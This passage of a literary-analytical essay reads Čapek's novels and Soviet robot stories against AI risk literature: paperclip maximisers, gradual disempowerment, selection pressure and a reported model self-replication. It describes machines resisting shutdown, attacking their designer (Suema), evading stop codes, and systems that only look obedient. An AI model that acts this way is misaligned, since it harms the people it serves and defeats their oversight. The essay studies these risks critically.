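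The economics is sounder than it looks, but it depends on the Absolute both overproducing goods and converting people. If tacks are free in one town and unobtainable in the next, a carter can make a good living by moving them. Čapek's narrator accordingly asks the merchants where they have gone, and it turns out that they have become ashamed of profit. Overproduction alone would probably have caused a slump and mass unemployment, but not famine, which also required the conversion of the people who distribute goods.

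The force that made the tacks could also have delivered them, and why it did not remains unexplained. Karburators also drive trains and ships, and one Karburator moves a river dredge to wherever it is needed without the crew touching anything. Marek makes a similar complaint when he says that the force should have begun by building a miraculous railway system.

### Tacks and paperclips

Bostrom's best-known example of a catastrophe, in *Superintelligence*, is an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. Like the Absolute, it makes small metal objects whether or not anyone has a use for them, and it isn't hostile to people. These similarities alone don't show that Čapek had the idea first.

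However, everything the paperclip machine does serves a specified goal. The Absolute makes tacks in a tack factory and beer in a brewery, so it isn't trying to maximise either.

Some of the Absolute's behaviour resembles instrumental convergence. It fetches its own raw materials, and when Marek tries to clog the first large Karburator with sand, he finds himself floating in the air. But a competent maximiser would also defend its factories and plan for people who might interfere with them. The Absolute lets a French lieutenant destroy more than two hundred Karburators in about a week, and it turns the merchants who could have distributed its goods into saints.

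Bondy and Marek disagree about this in a mountain hut where both have taken refuge. Bondy thinks the Absolute has a plan for world supremacy, since it already controls both industry and the masses. Marek, who has followed its actions in the newspapers, finds no consistency in them and calls them "the improvisations of omnipotence". He thinks the Absolute doesn't know what it wants. Bondy answers that the most senseless things in history were carefully executed plans. His warning is fair, because failing to see a plan doesn't prove there isn't one. But later events support Marek. The Absolute is a nationalist in the Italian cities, a conservative in England and a kind of high command in Germany, and once war begins it fights on both sides.

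The two cases therefore call for different remedies. A better goal might have made the paperclip machine safe, which is why much of the literature after Bostrom deals with how to specify one. The Absolute has no goal to correct, but Bishop Linda's limit on quantity could have helped, as could a way to stop the machines when the warehouse was full. In this respect the Absolute is closer to Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner because nobody stops it in time.

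### How the war begins

The war in *The Absolute at Large* grows out of the Absolute's other effect, religious conversion, and not out of the shortages. Everyone touched by the Absolute is certain they have found God, and churches, Freemasons, freethinkers and socialists all claim it as their own. The Catholic Church first denounces it as a fraud. Then Bishop Linda sees that the churches are emptying and decides that the Absolute "must be ours", and the Pope declares it a God. Governments use Karburators to stir up religious revolts in one another's colonies.

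In February 1944, Catholic workers at a pencil factory in Augsburg beat their Protestant foreman in a quarrel about the Virgin Mary. Two days later Bavaria declares a holy war on Prussia, and within weeks the fighting has spread across the world. By the autumn of 1953, thirteen of the 198 million men who have fought are still alive.

The Absolute hates no one and fills its converts with love for their neighbours, but they still kill each other. Bondy, who has escaped to a Pacific island, explains that God is infinite, so each believer grasps only a small piece and takes it for the whole. Tolerating someone with a different piece would mean admitting that one's own is only a fragment, so believers see such people as a threat. Klíma connects this idea with American pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey, whose philosophy Čapek studied during the First World War and whose distrust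 of universal systems he shared.

Destroying the Karburators doesn't end the war. Armies on every side target them first. Toni Bobinet, the French lieutenant, clears them out of France and makes atheism compulsory, then has himself crowned emperor and sets out to conquer the world. The narrator suggests that some remnant of the Absolute may still be at work, but by this time the war can continue largely without it.

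*Centenary of a serial* (2022), a paper on the novel's origins and reception, interprets it as saying that human beings cause mankind's downfall and are also the only ones who can save it. The claim that they can save it is generous, since the war ends because thirteen exhausted soldiers under a birch tree agree to go home, when there is almost nobody left to fight. Years later, some of the former prophets are eating sausages in a tavern, and the police have just raided what they believe is the last illegal Karburator. Since humanity recovers, even this war would not count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

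### Prokop's powder

The danger in *Krakatit* is an explosive, not a thinking machine, and the novel concerns what an inventor can do about a discovery that others want.

Prokop, a chemist who works alone in a wooden hut in Prague, has found that a fast enough detonation breaks up atoms and releases the energy inside them. He calls his explosive powder Krakatit, after the volcano Krakatoa. A trace of it left on his table explodes without visible cause, while about three ounces in a porcelain box beside it do not. He suspects that radio waves set the powder off.

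Injured and feverish, Prokop runs into Thomas, a former fellow student with large debts, and tells him too much. Thomas takes him home and puts him to bed. Prokop dreams that a professor is examining him on explosives, and recites the formula. When he opens his eyes, Thomas is bending over him with a pencil and notebook, asking how the explosive is made.

According to the summary in Standard Ebooks' edition of *Krakatit*, Prokop immediately sees the dangers of his discovery, and he does realize at once that an accident could flatten Prague. But when someone in another of his fever dreams asks why he would want to blow up the world, he can say only that it would be scientifically interesting. The thought of what Krakatit could do in a war frightens him later, when a stranger called Carson is already looking for him.

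Carson represents a foreign arms factory at Balttin, and Thomas has brought the factory four ounces of Krakatit and the formula. Carson describes the tests with delight, though they killed twelve people in two days. Then a laboratory boy left a pinch of the powder out overnight, and at 10:35 it exploded and killed about sixty more. Carson offers Prokop millions and the largest laboratory in the world, but Prokop refuses.

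Other buyers are already looking for Prokop. Glenn (2016), in *Radium Age 100 (71)*, lists a munitions manufacturer, a beautiful anarchist and a villain who may be the Devil. The villain is Daimon, who leads a group of conspirators. He takes Prokop up a hill to a transmitter that can detonate Krakatit from a distance and offers him power over the world. Much of this reads like a continuation of the fever, and SF Encyclopedia treats the explosive as an image of the sexual abyss into which Prokop falls. Still, the plot shows fairly accurately what an inventor can and can't keep secret.

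### What a refusal can achieve

When Carson makes his offer, Prokop has already lost most of what he could have withheld. Balttin has the formula and samples of the powder. Carson has also taken every flask and scrap of paper from the hut, and even had the stains scraped off the floor, so Prokop can no longer reconstruct his own experiments. Prokop still controls only the process that turns the formula into Krakatit. Thomas worked on it at Balttin for about six weeks and failed. Carson says his people may find it without Prokop's help, and Prokop tells him they won't.

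The value of Prokop's refusal depends on which of them is right. If nobody else can work out the process, he can keep Krakatit out of every arsenal by saying nothing. If others can, he gains only the time they need to do it. That could still matter, because a war might end or a government change before they succeed. But Prokop cannot tell how much time he has, and several things are shortening it. The explosions at Balttin have proved that Krakatit works, which gives others a strong reason to keep trying. Carson's newspaper advertisements seeking Prokop have attracted six impostors and the agents of several foreign powers. And Thomas has left Balttin to offer Krakatit to another state.

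Carson presents the sale as the safe choice. He says that anyone might have robbed the hut, and that Prokop won't have to worry any more if he sells. He has a point, because refusing would not take Krakatit out of the world. But selling would give a working process to a factory that has killed more than seventy people with four ounces of the powder and is seeking more of it. The sale also would not stop the other buyers, and it would give them more reason to hurry.

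Partial secrecy also creates a danger. The people at Balttin had the powder but did not know what set it off. Prokop works out from Carson's account that the grains that exploded had been lying on metal, and that a mixture with glycerine was safe because glycerine does not conduct. Knowing this earlier might have saved some sixty lives without revealing how to make Krakatit, but it would also have helped an enemy blow up someone else's stock.

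Near the end of the novel, Prokop goes to a rival factory in Grottup to warn Thomas, who is still trying to make Krakatit. He fails to persuade him, and Grottup blows up. Thomas wanted money and his employers wanted a weapon before their competitors had one, but nobody involved wanted this explosion. Prokop could not prevent it by keeping silent, because they already had the formula.

Burning Rossum's manuscript destroyed the secret of making Robots because nobody left alive could work it out again. Prokop can't destroy the secret of his explosive this way, because the world is full of other chemists who could rediscover it. Lem later gave the same problem to Lymphater, an inventor who destroys his own thinking machine.

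## War with the Newts and the arming of a workforce

G. H. Bondy, the industrialist who spread the Karburator, returns in Čapek's *The War with the Newts* (1936), this time to sell Newts, which are large, intelligent salamanders that live in shallow seas. People breed, sell, school and arm them, and have already sold them explosives by the time they ask for more room. The Newts eventually break up the continents to make more coast for themselves. Their aim is clear, whereas nobody could work out what the Absolute wanted.

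### From pearls to harbours

The trade begins with an act of kindness. Jan van Toch, the Czech-born captain of a Dutch ship, finds several thousand Newts in a bay near Sumatra, where sharks can eat more than twenty of them in an evening. The Newts quickly learn to open oysters with his knife. He gives them knives and harpoons, they bring him pearl oysters, and within a year they have killed about thirty sharks. With fewer sharks the Newts multiply, and soon the bay won't be able to feed them, so van Toch asks Bondy for a ship to carry them to other islands.

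When van Toch dies, Bondy's company has nearly six million Newts and too many pearls, whose price has fallen by 65 per cent. Bondy tells the shareholders that six million multiplied by fifty, and by fifty again, makes fifteen thousand million Newts in three years. One shareholder suggests letting them die. Another wants to sell only males, but isolated males stop working and often die, and sterilisation would cost too much. Bondy proposes selling the Newts as labour for harbours, dams and artificial islands, and reveals that 12,000 of them are already building docks in Saigon. The shareholders vote by 87 per cent to 13 for his Salamander Syndicate, which will be backed by £400 million. Bondy says afterwards that he got the idea from thinking how van Toch would have felt if his Newts had been left to die.

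Stopping at this point would probably have done the least harm. The company could still have given up moving Newts to new coasts, and no other industry needed them yet. But the shareholders would have lost money and many of the Newts would have starved, so a decent person might understandably have voted with Bondy.

Singapore soon has a market in Newts. A "Leading" Newt, trained as a supervisor, costs about $60, a squad of six "Heavies" $317 and a team of twenty ordinary workers $648. Dealers sell weak or crippled Newts by weight as "Trash". The Syndicate supplies nearly seventy million Newts in one quarter, while pirates club others on the beaches and sell the survivors.

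### One factory in five

Louise Zimmermann, who runs a girls' boarding house in Lausanne, campaigns for the Newts' education. She argues that civilisation cannot survive surrounded by beings it keeps in ignorance, which is a reasonable safety argument as well as a charitable one. States take over her schools and add technical subjects and pre-military exercises. Some Newts become scientists, and they eventually have hundreds of their own newspapers, though they never ask for civil rights.

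People also start to imitate the Newts. Governments remodel children's schools on the Newt schools. Fashionable young people copy the Newts' clipped speech, until few educated people are sure what "indeterminism" means. The public comes to value raising output above art and pure science, which it regards as a waste of time. A biologist who wonders how far the Newts might develop cannot get his article printed, because the editor thinks readers are tired of Newts.

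When an international labour office in Geneva considers banning Newt labour as unfair competition, employers and workers' delegates both object because the Newts have become customers. They order tools, food, explosives and machine parts of their own design. A fifth of the world's heavy industry and precision engineering depends on these orders, so a ban would put millions of people out of work. The office settles for nineteen paragraphs of restrictions, which everyone ignores.

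Busman's avalanche of orders in *R.U.R.* came from people who wanted Robots, but in *War with the Newts* the Newts also place orders themselves. Even a country that wanted no more Newts would therefore have factories that could not afford to lose them as customers.

People lose control of some beaches years before any fighting starts. In Durban, Newts build a dyke on a private beach without permission, and a court orders the port authority to demolish it. The authority replies that only Newts can do the demolition, and the judge says that technical details are no concern of the court. On a Dutch beach, a lifeguard orders a swimmer out of the water because the Newts have some kind of factory below and don't like bathers.

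### Pistols, then divisions

The Newts' first firearms are underwater pistols for use against sharks. A Hamburg scientist who cuts off Newts' limbs to watch them regrow remarks that they would make first-class animals for war if they were not so peaceable. France then passes a law setting out the Newts' duties in a mobilisation, and every other "civilised" state except Britain also claims their military service.

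The naval powers meet in London and agree on a convention of thirty-seven paragraphs that forbids arming Newts with anything heavier than a shark gun. A French newspaper welcomes the "disarming" of the Newts. But the conference rejects a British proposal that no state should make its Newts do military exercises, and a German one to keep the number of Newts in each state in proportion. None of the terms Čapek lists provides for inspection under water. Bondy's doorman, Mr Povondra, who collects cuttings about the Newts, soon reads that Italy has 60,000 armed Newts on the island of Lampedusa, within reach of French Tunis.

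The first clashes are small and confused. Newts fight back against a hunting party on the Cocos Islands, and farmers in Normandy shoot at Newts that have stolen their apples. The historian Alexander Lee, writing in *History Today*, also mentions strange explosions in the English Channel. German scientists discover a superior Nordic Newt in the Baltic, and Germany demands more coast for it.

### Why no state listens to X

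An anonymous pamphleteer signing as X then calls on all governments to stop employing and supplying the Newts. The plan is technically quite good, because the Newts have no furnaces and get their metal, explosives and turbines from people. An embargo might have held them back for years, but no state imposes one.

A simple game between two states, A and B, shows why. The numbers are illustrative, not Čapek's. Suppose a state that supplies its Newts gains 3 points from trade, new land and coastal defence. Each state that supplies them also makes the Newts more dangerous, which takes 2 points from each state. A state that stops while its rival continues loses another 2 points, because only the rival then has an army under the sea.

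| A's payoff, B's payoff | B stops | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A supplies** | 1, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B stops, A gets 1 by supplying and 0 by stopping. If B supplies, A gets −1 by supplying and −4 by stopping. A therefore supplies either way, and so does B, although both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

X tries to convince governments that the Newts are more dangerous than they think. Suppose everyone believes X, and the harm each supplier does to both states rises from 2 to 4. If B stops, A now does better by stopping too (0 instead of −1). But if B supplies, A still does better by supplying (−5 instead of −6). Each government would now keep to an embargo that it trusted the other to keep, but neither would begin one alone. The harm would have to rise above 5 before a state would stop regardless of what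 its rival did. Until then, another warning is less useful than a way to check what the other side is doing, which is hard because the Newts live on the seabed.

More states make the problem worse. If twenty states supply equal shares, one that withdraws gives up all its own gain but removes only a twentieth of the danger.

Britain holds back, keeping Newts out of its home waters but not out of its colonies. Members of Parliament complain that the country is falling behind, and the public panics when France extends its coast at Calais towards Dover. The Newts later blockade the British Isles despite this restraint.

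In *R.U.R.*, Domin wanted to make "National Robots" so that artificial workers could never unite, but he ran out of time to try it. In Čapek's later novel, *War with the Newts*, the Newts have different national owners and languages but still end up under one leader. Each state arms its own Newts mainly because of national rivalry, so the rivalry does not keep them weak.

### Buying the continents

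Part of Louisiana sinks in what looks like an earthquake. The Chief Salamander then announces on the radio that the Newts did it and will need more coast. Van Toch had noticed long before that their soft bodies could not stand the pressure of deep water. They need shallows, which they can make by blowing up land. The Chief Salamander offers to buy the land but threatens force if people refuse.

The powers meet the Newts' human lawyers in Vaduz, the capital of landlocked Liechtenstein. The European delegates try to save their own coasts by giving up a large part of China. Each government hopes to be flooded last, so the Newts never face a united opponent. Lee connects the concessions with the appeasement of Germany. The novel appeared two years before the Munich agreement.

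Meanwhile, the philosopher Wolf Meynert has published a book on the decline of mankind. He argues that people can never be happy because they are divided into nations, classes and races with conflicting interests. He claims that the Newts are all alike, so their world will be more harmonious and deserves to replace the human one. His premise that the Newts are alike is weak, since young and old Newts already quarrel violently over whether to imitate people. Even if it were true, a world without disagreement might contain little worth having.

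When a Newt appears in the Vltava in Prague, Povondra blames himself for everything because he once let van Toch in to see Bondy. He used to boast of this, and his wife had objected that the captain might have found someone else. Lee gives Povondra most of the blame, arguing that only he acts against his better judgement. The text hardly supports this. Povondra's usual instinct about visitors fails him, and he takes a chance on a stranger with no reason to expect harm. Morrison (2017), in *Before the Flood*, more convincingly criticises Povondra for spending years collecting reports of exploitation without objecting to any of it. Opening the door helped cause the disaster, but he is easier to blame for his indifference, which millions of newspaper readers shared.

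In the last chapter the author argues with an inner voice that wants him to save mankind. He answers that something might be done if it were only Newts against people, but that nobody can stop people from fighting people. He then reveals that the Chief Salamander is a man, a former sergeant-major called Andreas Schultze. The only ending he can find is a war between two Newt empires, which kills all the Newts and lets the human survivors come down from the mountains. Morrison's claim that Čapek concedes human extinction is inevitable leaves out these survivors. They survive because the Newts repeat a human mistake, and the author does not know what the survivors will do next.

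### A loss of control without a war

The first two-thirds of the novel have no villain, and neither does the best-known recent account of slow human decline, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this matters because nobody has ever seen that need disappear. If AI can do almost everything more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people will lose much of their power to steer them.

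Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their labour. The paper puts consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US output and labour's share at around 60 per cent. Firms that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't, so wages shrink, and so does the demand they pay for. In the milder case, people still live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the severe case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some cannot afford necessities.

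Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed human minds to carry them, and an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an idea going without human believers. They could also produce and test new ideas faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work that attributes mass schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police would have less reason to fear a strike or a revolt. The nearest existing cases are "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

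Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss in one system tends to spread to the others, so a healthy state may be unable to correct the economy, and voters may be unable to correct the state. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. A government that shares out AI wealth protects its citizens from poverty, but leaves them dependent on it when it no longer needs them. Countries that hold back are also at a disadvantage against their competitors.

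The paper proposes measuring human influence in each system, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic procedures and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. It also calls for research on how to align whole societies, because AI systems that each follow instructions faithfully could still produce a bad result together. But it regards limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic response, agrees about the danger and finds all the known options horrible.

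### Is losing power so bad?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, objected under Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper that a peaceful loss of relative power need not be bad. Aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution, he argues, but many did not become poorer, and most other people gained. AI systems might also deserve moral consideration, in which case their growing influence could be good in itself, as it is when children grow up and run their own lives. People could live on property and investments, as pensioners do. Each person is already far weaker than the rest of society, and the law still protects most people.

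The obvious reply is that a society run by AI might not enforce the law. Courts protect a pensioner partly because judges, police officers and voters expect to grow old themselves, and such a society might have no comparable reason to protect people. If AI systems also invested better than people, the human share of capital would keep shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that uses the same aristocrats to argue the opposite, that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly.

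Barnett is right that losing relative power is not a catastrophe by definition. The paper partly agrees, since living standards need not fall in its milder case. It still counts that case as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the economy towards ends they chose. Someone who cares mainly about human welfare could accept the milder case if it were stable, so the disagreement is largely about whether rights last once their holders can no longer defend them.

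The rentier-state comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the state, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody needed them.

Another objection is that people with obedient and very capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and ask for help. This may be the best reason for hope, but X's readers also had good advice, and each government still had a reason to ignore it.

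### What the novel shares with the paper

The novel most closely matches the paper in its treatment of military competition. Each of Čapek's states builds an army of Newts because its rivals have one, and the paper predicts that states will hand power to AI for the same reason. Lem later set such an arms race on the Moon.

The novel and the paper match less well on economics. In the paper, AI takes people's jobs and their wages disappear, whereas in the novel employment rises because the Newts buy so much. But people are no longer free to stop supplying the Newts, since much of their industry now serves Newt customers. This resembles a later stage in the paper, where most economic activity serves AI operations, though Čapek's humans reach it through full employment. His version is in some ways more worrying, because workers who benefit from the arrangement have little reason to protest.

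The Chief Salamander's offer to buy the coasts also has a counterpart in the paper, where AI-run businesses outbid people for land. Čapek's cultural satire is much lighter, but he shows people changing their schools and speech to suit their workers.

The Newts end up with one commander, a public demand and a campaign of destruction. The process described in the paper requires none of these, and could end with elections still taking place and no date on which anyone lost. If the commander is really a man, the novel's ending better fits another danger, in which a human takes control of a workforce that others armed.

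### Nazis, slaves or machines

The demand for living space, the Nordic Newt and the conference at Vaduz all point to Nazi Germany, and many readers would say that the Newts have nothing to do with machines. Gawarecka, in an entry titled *The War with the Newts*, notes that early readers took the novel mainly as a warning against fascism, but also finds many other subjects in it, including colonial abuses, large corporations and the making of an interchangeable "ideal employee". Morrison rejects the equation with the Nazis because the Newts are victims of the system they overthrow. The text strongly supports the colonial reading. A pirate whose friend compares the trade in Newts to the slave trade answers only that "Newts are newts", and American mobs burn Newts alive after false accusations of rape.

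All this is a good reason not to call the novel a prophecy of AI. It doesn't refute the argument about supply, which requires only that rival states depend on a workforce they also arm. That could be true of colonial troops, Newts or autonomous weapons. The Newts' suffering does not automatically carry over to AI. The Hamburg scientist and his assistant eat Hans, an educated Newt who worked in their laboratory and spent whole evenings talking with them. Whether an AI system can be wronged in this way is a separate question. *Book rec The War with the Newts as EA fiction*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends the novel for its treatment of non-human minds and misguided charity as well as existential risk.

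*Karel Čapek's 'War with the Newts' 1936 review* (Andreev, 2025) claims that the book illustrates the orthogonality thesis, because the Newts become highly intelligent while their goals remain alien. But many of their goals seem human. Young Newts take up football, flirting and fascism, and others order metal idols from arms manufacturers. An expert commission that Morrison quotes also finds them no more intelligent than the average person. Andreev also sees instrumental convergence in the Newts' pursuit of control. That is more plausible for their explosives, which are a means to an end, than for the coast, which they need to live on.

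Lossi 36's *The Newts are already here* (2026) fits the novel better. It treats the Newts as perfect students of human logic and stresses that each small step towards disaster seemed rational. It blames shortsightedness, which fairly describes Bondy's shareholders. But the governments that ignored X need not have been shortsighted, since a ruler who foresaw the flood could still have kept arming Newts for fear of being the only one to stop.

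## Soviet and Ukrainian stories of robots and self-copying machines

In *War with the Newts*, X's appeal fails because each government fears that its rivals will keep arming their Newts. Soviet authors, by contrast, usually portrayed artificial workers as dangerous because capitalists and generals own them.

The Ukrainian writer Volodymyr Vladko wrote an early robot story, *Idut robotari* ("Robots Are Coming"), a short novel that won a literary prize in 1929. He later expanded it, and it is now better known as *Iron Riot*, the title of the 1967 version. Its main characters are a journalist and a factory owner who is building robots. The 1935 Soviet film *Loss of Sensation*, also known in English as *Loss of Feeling*, borrowed from both Vladko and Čapek. Its robots have "RUR" on their chests, for Ripple's Universal Robots. But according to SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film, the engineer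 Jim Ripple is a minor detail in Vladko's book, if he appears there at all, so the theory that drives the film's plot originated with the film.

### Jim Ripple's theory

The film takes place in an unnamed English-speaking country that uses dollars. New machinery runs so fast that some workers collapse or go mad. Ripple, from a working-class family, wants to end capitalism without violence. He shows his relatives Micron, a child-sized robot that can operate a sewing machine, and says that robots like it will replace factory workers and make goods so cheap that capitalism collapses. His brother Jack answers that the capitalists will own the robots and the workers will have no jobs.

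Domin made nearly the same forecast in *R.U.R.*, except that he expected free goods to turn everyone into an aristocrat. Neither man explains how people without wages will get the goods. If robots make shirts for almost nothing, competition may well wipe out the profit on shirts. But the owners still have the robots, the land and the raw materials, and a worker with no income can't buy even a cheap shirt. Ripple doesn't explain how low prices would lead to the end of private ownership.

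He then goes to work for a government minister, whose son Hamilton tells industrialists and officers that robots will solve the "proletariat problem" because they cannot revolt. Ripple demonstrates a four-metre robot that he steers with a saxophone, and the guests set up a secret factory. During a general strike, the government sends robots to run the plant where Jack works. One accidentally injures a striker, the crowd stones Ripple, and soldiers shoot five people dead. Hamilton then steers the robots by radio into the workers' village, where they tear down the houses. Ripple tries to stop them with his saxophone, but they trample him.

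However, engineers among the strikers have studied Micron and built their own transmitter, and they are better at using it than Hamilton. A general is overjoyed to see the robots coming back from the village until an aide explains that the strikers are steering them.

These robots have no wishes, so all the danger comes from the people who command them. The film is therefore a useful correction to *R.U.R.*, where the massacre requires Robots who want to rule. It is also an early portrayal of something that worries Kulveit and colleagues, a government whose police cannot refuse an order. Hamilton's audience wants robots precisely because they cannot refuse.

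But the ending undermines the claim that ownership is the underlying problem. The strikers win without ever owning the robots, because they have learned how the radio control works, and the robots then crush Hamilton as readily as they crushed Ripple. After the revolution someone will still control the transmitter, and a socialist minister could be as tempted as a capitalist one by soldiers who never disobey. Common ownership would also do nothing about machines that stop obeying anyone, such as Radius, who would have given a cooperative much the same trouble as he gave Domin.

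### Cookling's crabs

Anatoly Dneprov (1919–1975) wrote about machines that operate without human control. Larque Press (2018) describes him as a distinguished physicist who worked at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In his story *Crabs on the Island* (1958), the military engineer Cookling and his assistant Bud land on a small tropical island with ten crates. Most contain bars of iron, copper and zinc, which the two men spread around the island. The last contains a metal crab that weighs about three kilograms and runs on sunlight.

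The crab cuts up metal with an electric arc, shapes the pieces in its mouth and assembles them into another crab on a platform under its body. It gets silicon for the solar cell from the sand. By the first evening there are eight crabs, and Cookling expects 64 the next day and 512 the day after. He wants to drop them behind enemy lines, where they would eat every tank, gun and aeroplane. He predicts more than ten million within ten days, which is too low, since at eightfold daily growth they would pass ten million on the eighth day.

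Suppose, using invented numbers, that an island has only enough metal for 1,024 crabs, including the first, and that their number doubles every eight hours.

| Hours | Crabs | Share of metal used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 256 | 25% |
| 72 | 512 | 50% |
| 80 | 1,024 | 100% |

Eight hours before the metal runs out, half of it is still unused, and twice as much metal would have lasted only eight hours longer. Once it runs out, a new crab can be made only from the remains of an old one. Suppose eight of the 1,024 crabs are slightly better at taking others apart, so that the ratio of good fighters to ordinary crabs doubles in each round of fighting. After seven rounds, about half of all crabs are good fighters, and after fourteen rounds, more than 99 per cent are, although the total number of crabs hasn't changed and nobody has chosen which ones survive.

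Each crab copies its parent rather than the original, so small errors accumulate. Cookling expects a war over metal to select the errors that help, so he sees no need to improve the drawings. Crabs have already begun to fight over zinc when he throws them four bars of cobalt. He has designed them to become aggressive when they taste it.

At first the war seems to go Cookling's way. Small, fast crabs appear that have large mirrors and no batteries, and they cut up two or three opponents at a time. But they can't store energy, so they all stop at sunset, and slow giants walk over and eat them. Cookling is annoyed, since he had wanted speed and a huge, slow crab is no use for sabotage. His plan had not accounted for night. In *The Invincible*, Lem later had the small machines win.

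Bud tries to stop the crabs in several ways. He smashes one with a crowbar, and others immediately turn the wreck into new crabs. He hits another and gets an electric shock from its shell. On the morning after the cobalt battle he breaks the mirrors of at least 150, but this too only gives the others more parts. When he asks Cookling where the crabs are vulnerable, Cookling can describe only the earlier models and says the present ones would need special study.

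In Dneprov's story, the crabs chase Cookling into the sea up to his chin one night but ignore Bud, who reasons that they would not have spared him if they had evolved a hatred of people. The next day a crab taller than a man lifts Cookling to its mouth, and Bud realises too late that the engineer has metal teeth. Bud smashes the crab's mirror, a spark jumps to Cookling's forehead and he dies.

Cookling had promised a safeguard, a secret code that would stop the crabs if they crossed into friendly territory. The story never tests it, but his own theory suggests that it would fail. Copying errors would sooner or later produce a crab that didn't respond to the code. Wherever people used the code, that crab could use the metal of the stopped crabs around it to make copies of itself.

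Waiting for rescue, Bud decides that intelligent people are wasting their minds on harming others. He thinks the crabs could have served a noble purpose, such as mining, if someone had guided their evolution. This underestimates the difficulty, because a crab that hands over its metal leaves fewer descendants than one that keeps it. A mining company would have to control which crabs were copied, and Cookling's design leaves that to the crabs.

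### Copying and selection

People had imagined machines that build machines long before 1958. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor who in 1833 planned machines that would cast their own replacements and increase tenfold every year. It also describes *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), a novel by the Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy, published four years before *R.U.R.* In the novel, Gulliver visits a planet of machines that build one another in groups of six or seven. They inspect every part and finish each new machine without a flaw, so they could multiply forever without evolving.

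John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself and evolve. His machine carries a tape with a complete description of the machine. One part reads the tape and builds what it describes, and another copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. All descendants inherit an error on the tape, but not a dent in the body. Dneprov's crabs have no tape or other master copy. A sensor compares the new crab with its parent's body, so a bent claw could become hereditary.

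Some random errors might still be useful, but the machines change at a speed that is hard to believe. The ship is due back in twenty days, which allows about sixty generations at three doublings a day. In that time, random errors produce electrified shells, dwarfs without batteries, and giants. The story's use of selection is sound, but its supply of useful errors is less convincing.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to software. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argued that AI development supplies all three, because companies try many systems, base new ones on those that succeed and drop the others. Since companies do the copying, his argument doesn't require machines that build machines. If systems that deceive people or gain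 influence do better in the market, those traits will spread even if nobody wants them. Hendrycks called a system "selfish" if its behaviour promotes its own spread at others' expense, whatever its motives.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2024 that competition among AI systems is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. They argued that it need not make the systems selfish if developers select for obedience and can recognise it, just as farmers have bred docile cattle. They agreed with Hendrycks that systems which copied themselves and competed without supervision could be very dangerous. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two freely available language models had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. Such copies are normally exact, though, so the models would also need a source of variation,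 such as retraining, to evolve.

Much therefore depends on whether the breeder can see the trait that matters. A farmer can see that a bull is aggressive, but a company that selects for systems that look obedient may get some that are merely good at looking obedient. That would support Hendrycks even though people did the selecting. Cookling stands in the water, rubs his hands and waits to see what survives, without trying to act as a breeder.

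### Suema and the scalpel

Dneprov's "Suema", also from 1958, has a single machine built for science instead of thousands. It appeared in English as "Siema", short for "self-improving electronic machine", in *More Soviet Science Fiction* (1962), an anthology of stories by Yefremov, Dneprov and others.

Suema's designer tells the story to a stranger on a night train. Suema starts as a metal column with a glass head that reads books and memorises only what is new. It begins to argue with him and question his orders, and when he threatens to disconnect it, it replies that it has no way of protecting itself. Later it persuades him that a machine needs to experiment to discover anything, so he gives it wheels, arms and a sense of touch.

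Suema and its designer are preparing a paper on how to model the human nervous system electronically. Suema finds the textbooks superficial and starts to examine the designer while he sleeps. One night he wakes to find it holding the scalpel he had taught it to use for sharpening pencils. It tells him he will have a few unpleasant hours and then die for the sake of science.

Suema needs to record the impulses in a living brain and has saved the last free space in its memory for this. It believes from its measurements that the designer will die of a brain disease anyway. Once it has the recording, it can finish the paper without him. He runs for the switch, but the machine gets there first and knocks him down. He survives because it cannot bend to reach the floor, and eventually he smashes its head with the end of his bed.

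The designer chose the goal himself, and a medical school would approve of it, but the means are harmful. Bostrom's later example of a machine that kills the person who asked it a mathematical question has the same structure, though Suema wants only one brain. Suema is also stranger, because it listens to the designer's objection and is not moved. He had once told Suema that it would never understand fear or pain, and had shrugged when it answered that it must then have a design fault.

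The stranger on the train suggests that Suema was like a car without brakes. The designer is delighted. The physiologist Pavlov had taught that nervous activity depends on both excitation and inhibition, and Suema had no inhibition. The designer says he can make the next machine completely safe, "and quite simply too". He gets off at the next stop in his pyjamas and catches a train home to start work.

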